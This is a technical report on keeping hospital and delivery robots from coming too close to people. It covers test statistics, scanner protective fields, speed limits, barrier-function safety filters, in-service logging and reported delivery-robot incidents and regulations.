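Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), on factory robots, warns that jobs within one run depend on what happened earlier, so counting them separately understates the uncertainty. The same applies to 30 encounters on one afternoon with the same dummy, lighting and battery charge. A common correction divides the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per session and ρ is the correlation between them. With 300 encounters in ten sessions of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the tests give about as much information as 77 independent encounters, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.9%. Spreading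 the same 300 encounters over more sessions would lower that limit.

The limit also applies only to the mix of encounters tested. If the team divides 300 encounters equally among the five scenarios, each scenario gets 60, and 60 encounters without a violation show only that the violation rate in that scenario is below about 5%. The robot could still commit a violation at one blind corner in 25. The team should set a target for each scenario and run more tests where a violation would do the most harm.

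Comparing two policies takes more runs than people tend to expect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites an example in which one policy's success rate is 18 percentage points higher after 20 trials of each. The policy with the higher rate still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse of the two.

### What simulation can establish

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight and repeat any of them exactly, which makes it good at finding faults. If a policy drives into a simulated child at a blind corner, the team has a specific case to reproduce with a dummy. Simulation is also the fairest way to compare two policies, since both can face the same people moving in the same way.

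Completing 30,000 simulated encounters without a violation shows a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 only for the simulated people, sensors and brakes. If the simulator omits people who step backwards, running it longer won't show how the robot behaves near them.

Even comparisons between policies can depend on the simulated crowd. When *PopNavShift* (2026) changed how simulated pedestrians behave, some controllers changed places in the ranking. A team should therefore test with several kinds of crowd and distrust any ranking that changes between them. The simulated people in *PopNavShift* are discs that don't move in groups or use wheelchairs, and the robot always knows exactly where they are, so a policy could do well there and still fail to detect a walking frame in a real corridor.

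A team can check how far to trust a simulator by running the same encounters in simulation and in physical trials, then comparing the results one by one. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, combining these paired results can reduce the number of physical trials needed by up to a quarter if the two sets agree closely, but gives no reduction if they are unrelated. Most of the physical testing is therefore still necessary, even with a good simulator.

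Testers can practically divide the work by first simulating tens of thousands of encounters using the robot's measured braking performance. They can then pick the 20 conditions with the deepest violations or the smallest margins and stage each one 15 times with a dummy, spread over different days. If the robot passes all 300 physical encounters, and the sessions are different enough to count as independent, its violation rate in that mix of difficult conditions is below 1%. Its rate on ordinary trips is probably lower still, provided the conditions chosen from the simulation really are the hardest.

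## Limiting speed and stopping the robot at run time

A robot can complete 300 staged encounters without a violation and still have a true violation rate of 1 in 100, so it also needs a safeguard that checks its movements while it works. The simplest is a scanner that stops the wheels when anything comes too near. More complex safeguards cap the speed or correct individual commands. A team can add any of them without retraining the policy.

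### Scanner fields that stop the robot

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot in a horizontal plane just above the floor. Engineers define zones, called fields, in this plane. When something enters the outer warning field, the robot can sound a signal or slow down. When something enters the inner protective field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and a separate circuit stops the robot, whatever the policy commands. Any object in the protective field triggers the stop, so the scanner doesn't have to recognise people.

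For a scanner on a vehicle, SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016), from a German sensor maker, gives the length of the protective field as

S_L = S_A + 65 mm + Z_R + Z_F + Z_B

S_A is the stopping distance, and the 65 mm covers measurement error. Z_R adds 350 mm if a retroreflector is within 6 m of the field, because strong reflections can distort the measurement. Z_F adds up to 150 mm for the foot, which the scanner misses. Z_B allows for brakes that weaken with age.

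The table shows the results of this rule with the usual assumed values, the full foot allowance, brakes 20% weaker than new, and no retroreflector. The last column shows the results of the separation formula without its allowances.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Protective field (m) | Distance needed if a person approaches at 1.6 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
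| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 2.88 |
| 1.5 | 1.58 | 2.07 | 4.46 |

The field is less than half the distance in the last column because SICK's calculation counts only the vehicle's speed and assumes that the person recognises the danger and stands still. That assumption may be fair for a trained warehouse worker, but not for a confused patient or a child. A hospital robot therefore needs longer fields, or a speed low enough for contact to be harmless. If the required field is longer than the scanner's range, the vehicle has to drive more slowly, according to the manual for an outdoor model, SICK (2022).

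The field offers little protection beside the robot. With the same allowances, it extends only 21.5 cm to each side, so a patient whom the robot passes with 0.40 m to spare doesn't trigger it until they step into the robot's path, which is too late at 1 m/s. The corridor walls limit how much wider the field can be. The Toyota robot, which is 65 cm wide, would need a field 1.08 m wide in its 1.6 m corridor. A nearby retroreflector would increase that to 1.78 m, which is wider than the corridor, so the walls would stop the robot.

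The right field depends on speed, so scanners store several. SICK's brochure *SAFETY BEYOND LIMITS* advertises up to 128 fields, which engineers can match to speeds, loads or curves. The robot has to switch fields early enough. Suppose it drives at 0.5 m/s towards someone standing 0.95 m ahead, then speeds up to 1 m/s. The person is outside the 0.52 m field but inside the 1.14 m one. If the scanner switches to the longer field before the robot accelerates, the robot stops within 0.28 m. If it switches only after the robot reaches 1 m/s, the gap has shrunk to about 0.58 m and the robot can't stop in time.

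### What a performance level covers

A protective field is useful only if the equipment that monitors it and stops the robot works. ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for detecting people in front of driverless trucks, covers rates from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million hours.

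At the highest failure rate that level d allows, a fleet of 100 robots that each work 12 hours a day would have 0.44 dangerous failures a year, or about one every 2.3 years. Such a failure injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anybody notices the fault.

The required performance level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the scanner, safety controller and brakes have 5, 3 and 4 dangerous failures per ten million hours. Each meets level d alone, but their combined rate of 12 per ten million hours meets only level c. SICK therefore requires the connected controls to meet the required level too. The scanner also has paired safety outputs, and the machine must stop if either one switches off.

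A performance level covers equipment faults, but not people whom a working scanner misses. SICK limits the scan plane to 200 mm above the floor so that the scanner detects people lying down, but the beam then passes beneath someone leaning out of bed. The 150 mm allowance for feet is also less than the 200 to 300 mm that a shoe can require. DGUV warns that detection is very imprecise near the edges of a field.

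A buyer should also check the permitted use. In the manual for its outdoor scanner, SICK defines an industrial area as one the public can't enter, which excludes most pavements and hospital corridors.

### A speed limit from the measured gap

Fields change in steps, but a robot that measures the gap to a person can adjust its speed limit continuously. Setting the stopping distance equal to the gap d and solving for speed gives

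v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

for a person who stands still. For a person approaching at speed v_h, the limit is

v = −(a·t + v_h) + √((a·t + v_h)² + 2a·(d − v_h·t))

The table again assumes a reaction time t of 0.3 s and a braking rate a of 1.0 m/s².

| Gap (m) | Limit if the person stands still (m/s) | Limit if the person approaches at 1.6 m/s (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.26 |
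| 2.0 | 1.72 | 0.68 |
| 3.0 | 2.17 | 1.04 |

If the gap, the braking values and the person's speed are right, the robot stops before contact, though the person can still walk into it afterwards. The robot must also detect people early enough to obey the limit. A robot driving at 1 m/s when it first detects a walking person 2 m away is already over the limit of 0.68 m/s, and may not stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

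Small errors in measuring the gap matter most at close range. If a scanner measures 0.5 m to a shin and the shoe extends 0.3 m further toward the robot, the true gap is 0.2 m, and the robot's speed limit near a standing person falls from 0.74 to 0.40 m/s.

The idea goes back to the dynamic window approach, which Dieter Fox, Wolfram Burgard and Sebastian Thrun published in 1997. Their planner considers only admissible speeds, those from which the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle on the curve it would follow. The original limit, v ≤ √(2a·d), leaves out reaction time. At a gap of 0.5 m it allows 1.0 m/s, but a robot that takes 0.3 s to react can stop in time only from 0.74 m/s or less.

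Choosing which gap should set the speed limit is harder, but applying the limit to people in every direction seems worth the small delay. If the limit applies only to people ahead, the robot can pass a patient at full speed with 0.40 m to spare. If it applies in every direction, the robot has to slow to 0.64 m/s for a patient who stands still, which adds about a second over a 2 m stretch. At that speed, it would still hit a patient who steps out 0.2 m ahead, but with about 40% of the energy of an impact at 1 m/s.

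### Correcting a command with a barrier function

A speed cap handles one quantity at a time, while a robot near several people and a wall may have to brake and steer together. A control barrier function puts such conditions in a common form. Engineers define a number h that depends on the robot's state and its surroundings. States with h ≥ 0 form the safe set, and h = 0 is its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

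dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition therefore stays there.

For a person standing straight ahead, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v·t − v²/(2a)

If u is the commanded acceleration, negative for braking, then

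dh/dt = −v − (t + v/a)·u

Suppose the robot drives at 0.8 m/s with the person 1.0 m ahead. It needs 0.56 m to stop, so h = 0.44 m. The policy commands a steady speed, u = 0, which makes h fall by 0.80 m/s. With α = 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.44 m/s, so the command is unsafe. Solving the condition for u gives

u ≤ (0.44 − 0.80) / (0.3 + 0.8) = −0.33 m/s²

The filter replaces the command with the closest one allowed, which is gentle braking at 0.33 m/s². After one 0.15 s step, the robot's speed is 0.75 m/s and the filter repeats the calculation. If the person were 3 m away, h would be 2.44 m and the filter would leave the policy's command unchanged.

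The constant α sets how early the robot responds. In the same situation, α = 0.5 would require braking at 0.53 m/s², while α = 2 would let the robot continue for now and brake harder later. Even at the edge of the safe set, this h never requires more than the assumed 1.0 m/s², so the brakes can always provide the required deceleration.

When the filter can also adjust steering, a small optimisation finds the allowed combination of acceleration and turning rate closest to the policy's command. The guarantee holds only if the filter has the correct gap and braking model and can find an allowed command at every step. The proof also assumes continuous correction, but a real filter works in steps. At 0.8 m/s the robot covers 12 cm in 0.15 s, so the developers need to add a margin.

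### States with no way out

The barrier above is based only on braking. Reachability, the method behind ShieldVLA's training, also includes steering. It identifies inevitable collision states, in which no manoeuvre can prevent contact.

Suppose a round robot moves at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 1 rad/s. A person stands 0.70 m ahead on its centre line. The robot travels 0.30 m before it responds, then needs 0.50 m to brake but has only 0.40 m left. Braking and turning together as hard as possible shifts it sideways by only about 10 cm, so it hits the person. At the same speed and distance, the same manoeuvre would avoid a person who overlaps the robot's path by only 5 cm.

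A filter that checks only distance, with a threshold of 0.5 m, would classify both cases as safe and start braking too late. The braking barrier would classify both as unsafe because h is −0.10 m. Reachability distinguishes the two cases, but the extra freedom it gives the robot is less useful near people than it appears, because someone who notices the robot may step to the same side.

The value V of a state s is the same kind of margin that ShieldVLA estimates, here the smallest gap still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can:

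V(s) = min( gap now, best V it can reach at the next step )

For the person on the centre line, V is negative even though the gap is 0.70 m, because contact is unavoidable. The calculation can also allow for the worst movement a person might make within a stated limit.

Computing V takes seconds to minutes even for robots with only a few state variables, which is too slow when people keep moving. Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solved examples in advance. In several of these designs, the network learns only a correction of zero or more, which the software subtracts from the measured distance. Because the correction is never negative, the predicted safe set cannot overlap an obstacle on the map, even when the network is wrong. The network can still classify an inevitable collision state as safe, so the robot may brake too late.

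### A filter that needs only a camera

A barrier function normally requires the positions and speeds of everyone nearby. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network that does not need this information. In a photorealistic simulation, a "teacher" filter uses exact positions and a barrier function to correct a navigation policy's commands. A "student" network learns to reproduce the corrections from three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the policy's command. Each correction takes 9.2 ms on the robot's own computer.

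The teacher accounts for a person only if they appeared in at least one of the three images, since the student couldn't learn to react to someone it had no sign of. The teacher also adds a margin in case the person changes speed or direction.

The researchers combined three navigation policies with three places: a lobby, a library and an outdoor area. They ran 100 simulated and 10 physical trials for each combination. Each row of the table averages all nine combinations, so a simulated row covers 900 trials and a physical row covers 90. SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF are earlier filters that use three-dimensional models of the scene. In these tests, they also received the person's exact position.

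| Setting and filter | Success | Hit a person | Hit an object | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no filter | 48.9% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| Simulation, camera-only filter | 74.0% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 12.1% |
| Simulation, teacher | 76.8% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| Simulation, SAFER-Splat | 63.0% | 19.8% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
| Simulation, NeRF-CBF | 37.0% | 18.7% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Real robot, no filter | 41.1% | 32.2% | 24.4% | 2.2% |
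| Real robot, camera-only filter | 68.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

On the real robot, the filter cut collisions with people from 29 to 10 in 90 trials. That is a large improvement for poor policies, but hitting a person in one of every nine trials is far from acceptable on a ward.

The average reported clearance in simulation also rose, from 0.20 to 0.32 m. But the researchers count every failed trial as zero clearance, so the average rises whenever more trials succeed. Among successful trials alone, the average works out to 0.41 m without the filter and 0.43 m with it. The filter therefore prevented many collisions without giving people noticeably more room.

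In one physical condition, the outdoor area with a policy trained by imitation, average clearance fell from 0.13 m without the filter to 0.07 m with it, even though successful trials rose from three to five. The successful trials must therefore have averaged about 0.43 m without the filter and 0.14 m with it. Eight successful trials are too few to establish a trend, but they show why evaluators should report clearance separately for successful trials.

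Without the margin for changes in a person's movement, the student's collisions with people in simulation rose from 10.8% to 15.3%, while its success rate barely changed. Each student was also trained for a single place, so a hospital would need to simulate its own building and train a new filter.

### More room for people than for furniture

The filters described so far treat a patient and a chair alike. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) gives people a wider margin than objects. Its four-legged robot maps its surroundings from laser and depth measurements, and a camera network labels the people on the map. A tracker keeps each label for a while after the person leaves the camera's view. The filter applies a stronger "repulsion" at the edges of people than of objects, with strengths the team set by hand.

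In a test of the margin, a person walked towards the robot in a U-shaped space until three walls and the person enclosed it. When people and walls repelled the robot equally, it settled almost exactly in the middle. With repulsion set to 1.7 for people and 0.5 for walls, it settled 0.32 m from the middle, on the side away from the person. An assessor can't tell from this shift in position how large the gap was.

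If the camera network mistakes a person for an object, the robot still avoids them but leaves less room, which is a much milder failure than missing them entirely. The proof of safety assumes a correct map, a fixed heading and a robot that can change its velocity instantly, so it leaves out braking distance. The map reaches only 2.5 m in each direction, less than the 2.88 m needed at 1 m/s when someone walks towards the robot.

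### A learned filter on a humanoid

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, master's thesis, November 2026) uses a learned reachability value on a Unitree G1. If the value of the next walking command falls below a threshold, a second policy takes over and steers the robot to safety. The obstacles were plastic bins, so the results don't measure safety around moving people.

Li placed a bin near the robot's path in ten physical set-ups. Without a filter, the robot always hit it. With a camera-only filter trained in simulation, the robot collided in eight set-ups. After the filter was trained further on 157 recorded walks with the real robot, it collided in five. With a filter that used both laser and camera, the robot collided in two set-ups before the extra training and one after it. Because there were only ten set-ups, the true collision rate in that last case could be as high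 as 39%, at 95% confidence.

Two design choices would matter more around people. The filter ran on a separate computer with a large graphics card, so the robot depended on a connection that can be slow or fail. The software also averaged its camera features over the last ten frames, which span about two thirds of a second. Someone who has just stepped out appears in only the newest of these frames, unlike a bin, which looks the same in all of them.

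### The guide robot that protects its user first

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (Golemo, Moniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that leads a blind person by a handle. Sensors in the handle's joint measure where the user is walking. The learned policy prioritizes the user's clearance over the robot's, so it may steer the robot close to an obstacle.

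To protect the robot, a separate filter reads the laser measurements directly and reduces forward speed as an obstacle gets nearer, down to zero at a critical distance. The filter also blocks sideways movement towards an obstacle and gently moves the robot away if it is already too close.

The researchers compared the policy with a conventional planner that didn't account for the user's position, running the filter with both. On a course with a rubbish bin and a planter, the planner led the user into the bin in all three runs. The policy kept the user clear in all three, but the robot touched the planter in two. On a winding bridge, the planner led the user into the edge in every run. With the policy, the robot collided twice but the user never did.

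The filter did not protect the user because its rules cover only the robot's body. It could even push the robot sideways towards a user walking on the other side. For a guide robot, the filter should treat the robot and user as one wide shape, with a required clearance for each.

The filter didn't reliably protect the robot either. The policy sent new commands only four times a second, and the laser map was updated about five times a second, so late information may have contributed to the failures. The team also tried to measure how Milo passes pedestrians but couldn't make the encounters repeatable. In informal runs, Milo avoided people coming towards it but sometimes sidestepped abruptly when someone overtook it.

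### Objections to filters, and how far the replies go

A filter can't protect a person the robot's sensors don't detect. The teacher in the camera study was given people's exact positions, but only for those in the recent images, and it still hit someone in 7.3% of simulated trials. Better learning alone wouldn't remove those collisions. A wider field of view would help, and so would a sensor that responds to any object without having to recognise it. The remaining risk has to be reduced by limiting the robot's speed, as with the low limits worked out earlier for blind corners.

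A learned filter also lacks a certificate. The barrier proof covers the teacher's calculation but not a network that imitates it, and no one has a failure rate from which to assign a performance level. A safety-rated scanner can stop the robot when the filter fails, which is enough to protect a person standing ahead. The scanner field may be too small to protect someone who is beside the robot or walking towards it, so in those cases the team should rely on a low speed limit that a safety-rated controller enforces.

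When several conditions apply at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Suppose the robot must drive no faster than 0.3 m/s because of a person ahead, but at least 0.5 m/s because of a trolley coming up behind. A poorly chosen barrier can cause the same problem with only one person. If the person in the earlier example walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot must brake at 1.8 m/s² to meet the condition, which is more than its brakes can deliver. Subtracting the full separation distance in h fixes this second case, because the robot then starts braking early enough for its brakes to meet the condition.

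For the trolley, the developers have to decide in advance which condition to relax. Braking is usually the better choice for a robot that can safely stand still, because whoever is pushing the trolley may also be able to stop. But stopping whenever the software finds no allowed command can keep the robot from finishing its task in time. NeRF-CBF does this, and it timed out in 29.4% of simulated trials.

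When a policy is trained behind a filter that corrects every dangerous command before it takes effect, an unsafe policy can earn as much reward as a safe one. Suppose the filter later misses one dangerous situation in 100, independently of the policy. A policy that would cause a violation in 20% of encounters on its own would then cause one in every 500 encounters with the filter, compared with one in every 10,000 for a policy that would do so in 1% of encounters. During training, developers can deduct reward for each correction in proportion to its size. They can then test the policy in simulation with the filter switched off, and should report the violation rates with and without the filter.

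The last objection is that a robot that keeps stopping annoys staff, and someone may shorten its fields to keep it moving. Suppose an operator cuts the field for 1 m/s from 1.14 m to the bare stopping distance of 0.80 m. The robot still stops just in time if its brakes are new and the person's feet don't extend towards it, but once the brakes are 20% weaker, it hits a standing person at about 0.45 m/s.

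Driving more slowly is a better way to reduce stops. At 0.8 m/s, the field is only 0.86 m long with every allowance intact, and a 50 m corridor takes 12.5 s longer than at 1 m/s. SICK protects the scanner's configuration with passwords, so a hospital can give the password for changing fields to the person responsible for the safety case rather than to staff waiting for a delivery.

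## Watching for violations after release

A fleet of delivery robots can easily encounter 12,000 people in a week. A test team would need ten working weeks to stage that many encounters at two minutes each. If the operator records the encounters in service, they are the best evidence of how often the robots come too close to people.

### What to log

As in the tests, an encounter starts when the robot is driving and a person comes within 3 m.

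| What to record | When |
|---|---|
| Gap to the nearest person, and that person's speed and direction | Every control step |
| The robot's own speed and direction, including reverse | Every control step |
| Distance required at that speed | Every control step |
| The policy's command and the command the motors received | Every control step |
| Protective stops, with the distance the robot took to stop | Every stop |
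| Contacts and remote operators' commands | Every event |
| Software version, network weights, and filter and scanner settings | Every encounter |
| Load, location and floor | Every encounter |

Comparing the commands before and after the filter shows each time the filter intervened and by how much. If it starts intervening more often, the policy is getting worse, even if the filter still prevents every violation.

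Protective stops also test the brakes. With the assumed values, a robot moving at 0.8 m/s should stop in 0.56 m. If that distance increases to 0.64 m and the reaction time hasn't changed, the braking rate has fallen by 20%.

The log takes up little space. At ten numbers per step, a ten-second encounter takes about 2.7 kB, and the week's 12,000 encounters take 32 MB. Camera images need far more space and may be illegal to keep. In Hoboken, New Jersey, pavement robots may not store personal information, according to NJDOT BPRC, a state resource centre for walking and cycling. Where the rules allow, the operator should keep the raw sensor data from the 30 s before each contact or protective stop.

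The violation rate is then

rate per 1,000 = 1,000 × (encounters with at least one violation) / (all encounters)

The operator should calculate the violation rate separately for the stopping distance and for the full separation distance. Few robots can keep the full separation distance in a narrow corridor, so most violations counted in a combined rate would be slow, harmless passes.

### An update that speeds up deliveries

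Suppose a hospital group installs new software on all its robots. The figures in this example are invented. A violation here means that a robot's gap to a person ahead fell below its stopping distance.

| Measure | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Hours driven by all robots | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deliveries per hour | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Success rate | 99% | 99% |
| Mean smallest gap | 0.95 m | 0.95 m |
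| Encounters | 12,000 | 13,800 |
| Encounters with a violation | 48 | 110 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Deliveries rose by 15%, and the success rate and average gap didn't change. But the share of encounters in which a robot came closer than the required distance doubled. Because the robots also met more people, the number of violations rose to 2.3 times the earlier number.

One possible cause is a higher speed near people. If the update raised it from 0.8 to 1.0 m/s, the stopping distance grew from 0.56 to 0.80 m. A robot 0.70 m from someone ahead used to have room to stop, but would now be 0.10 m short.

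The difference between the two rates is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Encounters on the same ward resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent encounters would. Even if this quadrupled the variance, the difference would still be about two standard errors, which is enough to justify restoring the old speed limit while engineers investigate.

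The hospital group could have found the problem with less risk by updating half the robots first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 8 violations per 1,000 encounters, it would have needed about 5,800 encounters with each version, which takes this fleet about a week. Both halves should drive the same routes at the same times of day, because a busy ward can also raise the rate.

### When to slow down, change the route or halt the fleet

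The operator should set alarm thresholds before release, because a manager who has just gained 15% more deliveries has a reason to argue for looser ones. The thresholds below are suggestions for this fleet and don't come from a standard.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| 70 or more violations in 12,000 encounters | Lower the speed limit near people |
| One violation with less than half the required distance left | Review the recording the same day |
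| A quarter of the week's violations in one place, or any contact there | Withdraw the route |
| A stop more than 10% longer than calculated | Take that robot out of service and test its brakes |
| An injury, a failed safety-rated stop, or contact with a person missing from the log | Halt all robots with the same software and hardware |

If encounters were independent, a fleet with the old rate of 48 violations a week would reach 70 in a week by chance only about once in ten years. After the update, the fleet would reach 70 on the fifth day. False alarms would be more frequent if many encounters were similar, but a false alarm would only slow some deliveries.

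When a fleet is halted, some robots may have to clear a crossing or a fire door before they stop. But a robot that has just touched a person should stay still until someone has checked where that person is.

Some changes call for new tests even without an alarm. The team should repeat the braking tests after any change to the tyres, brakes or load, the detection tests after moving a scanner or installing a new detector, and the staged encounters after installing new network weights. A new route needs tests at its own ramps and blind corners, and a move from an office to a children's ward needs new assumptions about how people behave.

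### People missing from the log

A robot that fails to detect a person logs neither the encounter nor any violation. In March 2026, a Serve robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. Serve said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall, according to AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users*. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, broke a panel at a second shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that Serve then changed its software to slow its robots near bus shelters. People could see the broken glass without checking a log, but a robot that brushes past an undetected person leaves no such evidence.

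A fixed camera can show how much the robots' logs miss. Suppose one records 1,000 encounters in a hospital corridor. The logs contain 980 of them, including four violations in which a robot came too close to a person. The video shows the same violation in six of the 20 missing encounters. The true rate is then 10 violations per 1,000 encounters, about two and a half times the logged rate.

A worse detector can make the logged violation rate fall. The operator should therefore also watch the number of encounters per delivery, which was 4.0 in both weeks of the example. If it drops to 3.5 on the same routes, either the corridors are emptier or the robots are failing to detect people.

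People can do some of this checking without cameras. For *Robots Among Us*, students in San José followed a set protocol to observe Kiwibot delivery robots among pedestrians in 2021, and interviewed passers-by. Observers can notice when a person jumps aside to avoid a robot, an encounter the robot might log as an ordinary pass with plenty of room.

Complaints help only if people know where to send them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman who called around about an Avride delivery robot and couldn't find out which agency was keeping track. Displaying a phone number and an identification number on each robot would help, as long as someone outside the company also receives the complaint.

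### The Tallinn bus crash

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot making a delivery for Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that up to nine people were hurt, citing the city's transport company. Kaper's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (2026) reports that the bus's camera recorded the impact pushing the robot across the road.

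Starship said the robot had misread the signal and named three factors: night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals (*A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, The Machine Record). The company's own explanation may well be right, but the police had not yet established the cause when the first reports appeared, and The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, links no finding from a regulator or court.

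The two sides also disagree about what happened next. The transport company said the robot left before the police arrived. Starship said its telemetry showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Both accounts could be true if the police took longer than that to arrive.

An encounter log that records the gap to the nearest pedestrian might show nothing unusual for this crash, because the injured people were inside the bus. A robot that crosses roads therefore needs a second log of the signal it detected, its confidence in that reading, nearby vehicles, and whether the decision to cross came from software or a remote operator. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during its investigation, a sensible response while the cause is uncertain.

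### The Arizona lawsuit

In a lawsuit reported in July 2026, a parking attendant at Arizona State University alleges that a Starship robot knocked her down in September 2023, when she was 73. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) summarises the court papers. She alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed without warning as she walked behind it and struck her lower leg. She is suing Starship for negligence and a defective product. She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her.

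According to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*, the robot began to drive away, then reversed towards the pedestrian again while she was on the ground. Accounts differ on whether it touched her a second time. The police recorded a cut on her arm, and her lawyers say she also had a spinal fracture that left her with a lifelong impairment (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026).

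Starship said the contact happened "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle", according to AI Incident Database's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024). Carey (2026) reports in *Can You Believe It?* that the company, in its answer to the lawsuit, blames the attendant's negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party. No court had ruled on the claims in these reports.

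If Starship's first account is right, the robot reversed away from one hazard into another. The log should show whether its sensors detected the attendant behind it, how large the gap was, and whether software or the operator gave the command to reverse.

A low speed would not guarantee safety either. At an assumed 0.3 m/s, a fully loaded 35 kg robot has only 1.6 joules of kinetic energy. That is unlikely to injure a leg directly, but a bump can trip someone in mid-step, and a fall can break an older person's bones. The force limits described earlier cover only the robot's impact on the body, so they do not account for injuries from a fall.

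### Other injuries, and the missing count

Several other reported cases involve cyclists. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, mentions a cyclist who suffered a head injury and a broken collarbone. In Austin, a cyclist is suing Avride after a collision at an intersection. Avride denies the allegations and says the cyclist's negligence contributed, according to KUSJ-FM, a local radio station.

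The 3 m threshold for an encounter is also too short for cyclists. If a cyclist rides at 5 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s, the cyclist covers 6.5 m before the robot has stopped. The robot travels 0.80 m in that time, so the required distance is 7.3 m, and an outdoor log has to start well before the cyclist is within 3 m.

Accounts of incidents with shop robots have also conflicted. In July 2016, the parents of a 16-month-old said a Knightscope security robot weighing about 136 kg had knocked their child down in a Californian shopping centre and run over one of the child's feet. Knightscope said its robot had veered away and the child had run backwards into it. Records of the robot's speed and its distance from the child would help settle such a dispute.

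These cases aren't enough to calculate an injury rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that no US federal agency tracks complaints about delivery robots, so there is no national total. Starship had completed more than six million deliveries by 2024, which suggests that serious injuries are rare per delivery, but minor ones may never reach the press. Hospitals usually record collisions internally, where outsiders can't count them.

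### Tracing a crash to a reward for speed

No public account of these cases attributes them to a reward for speed. Starship's explanation of the Tallinn case involves a traffic signal, and Serve's explanation of the Chicago case involves glass. Such a reward could still have contributed. A policy that loses points for waiting may cross with less certainty about the signal than a policy without that penalty, though there is no public evidence that this happened in Tallinn.

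To show that a reward contributed to a crash, investigators would need to take four steps:

1. Establish from the log that a learned policy chose the speed or movement, rather than a hand-written rule, a safety filter or a remote operator.
2. Obtain the exact network, its reward weights and its discount factor.
3. Replay the encounter in a simulator with the robot's measured sensors and brakes, and vary the starting positions slightly.
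4. Retrain the policy several times with a weaker reward for speed and nothing else changed, then replay the same encounters.

If the original policy hit the person in 300 of 1,000 replays and the retrained policies hit the person in about 20, the reward would be a likely contributor. If all of them hit the person about 300 times, investigators should look elsewhere, probably at the sensors or brakes. Investigators need several retrained policies because two training runs with the same reward can produce quite different behaviour.

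### Who sets the rules and who must report

Arizona allows delivery robots to travel at up to 12 mph (5.4 m/s) in pedestrian areas. Under Arizona Legislature's *28-1225. Areas of operation; speed limits*, a local authority can lower this limit where it judges it unsafe, but not below 7 mph (3.1 m/s). A town therefore cannot use this power to hold robots to walking pace on a crowded pavement. With the braking values used throughout, a robot needs 16 m to stop from 12 mph and 5.8 m from 7 mph. Braking at 0.5 g, as Serve's robots are designed to do, reduces these distances to 4.5 m and 1.9 m.

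Arizona also requires robots to yield to pedestrians (Counsel Stack, *Arizona § 28-1224*) and their operators to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance (Counsel Stack, *Arizona § 28-1228*). These rules help determine who pays after a collision, but they don't specify how much distance a robot must keep from people.

Chicago has more control over its robots because they run under a pilot programme. According to WBEZ, two city offices review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, and the programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council renews it. CBS News reports that campaigners want the city to release its safety and accessibility findings. Publishing violations per 1,000 encounters, along with how each company defines them, would let residents compare the two fleets.

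The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), as corrected, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to investigate complaints where the risks warrant it, and to tell the authorities immediately if a machine they have sold presents a risk. It doesn't require them to report every close pass.

The EU Machinery Regulation has stricter rules for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. An independent body must assess these systems before sale. Their control systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and record data on safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. A network with fixed weights fits the description less clearly than one that keeps learning in service, so a manufacturer should settle early whether the rules apply. A separate safety-rated scanner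 can simplify the assessment, because the navigation policy then doesn't have to perform the safety function.

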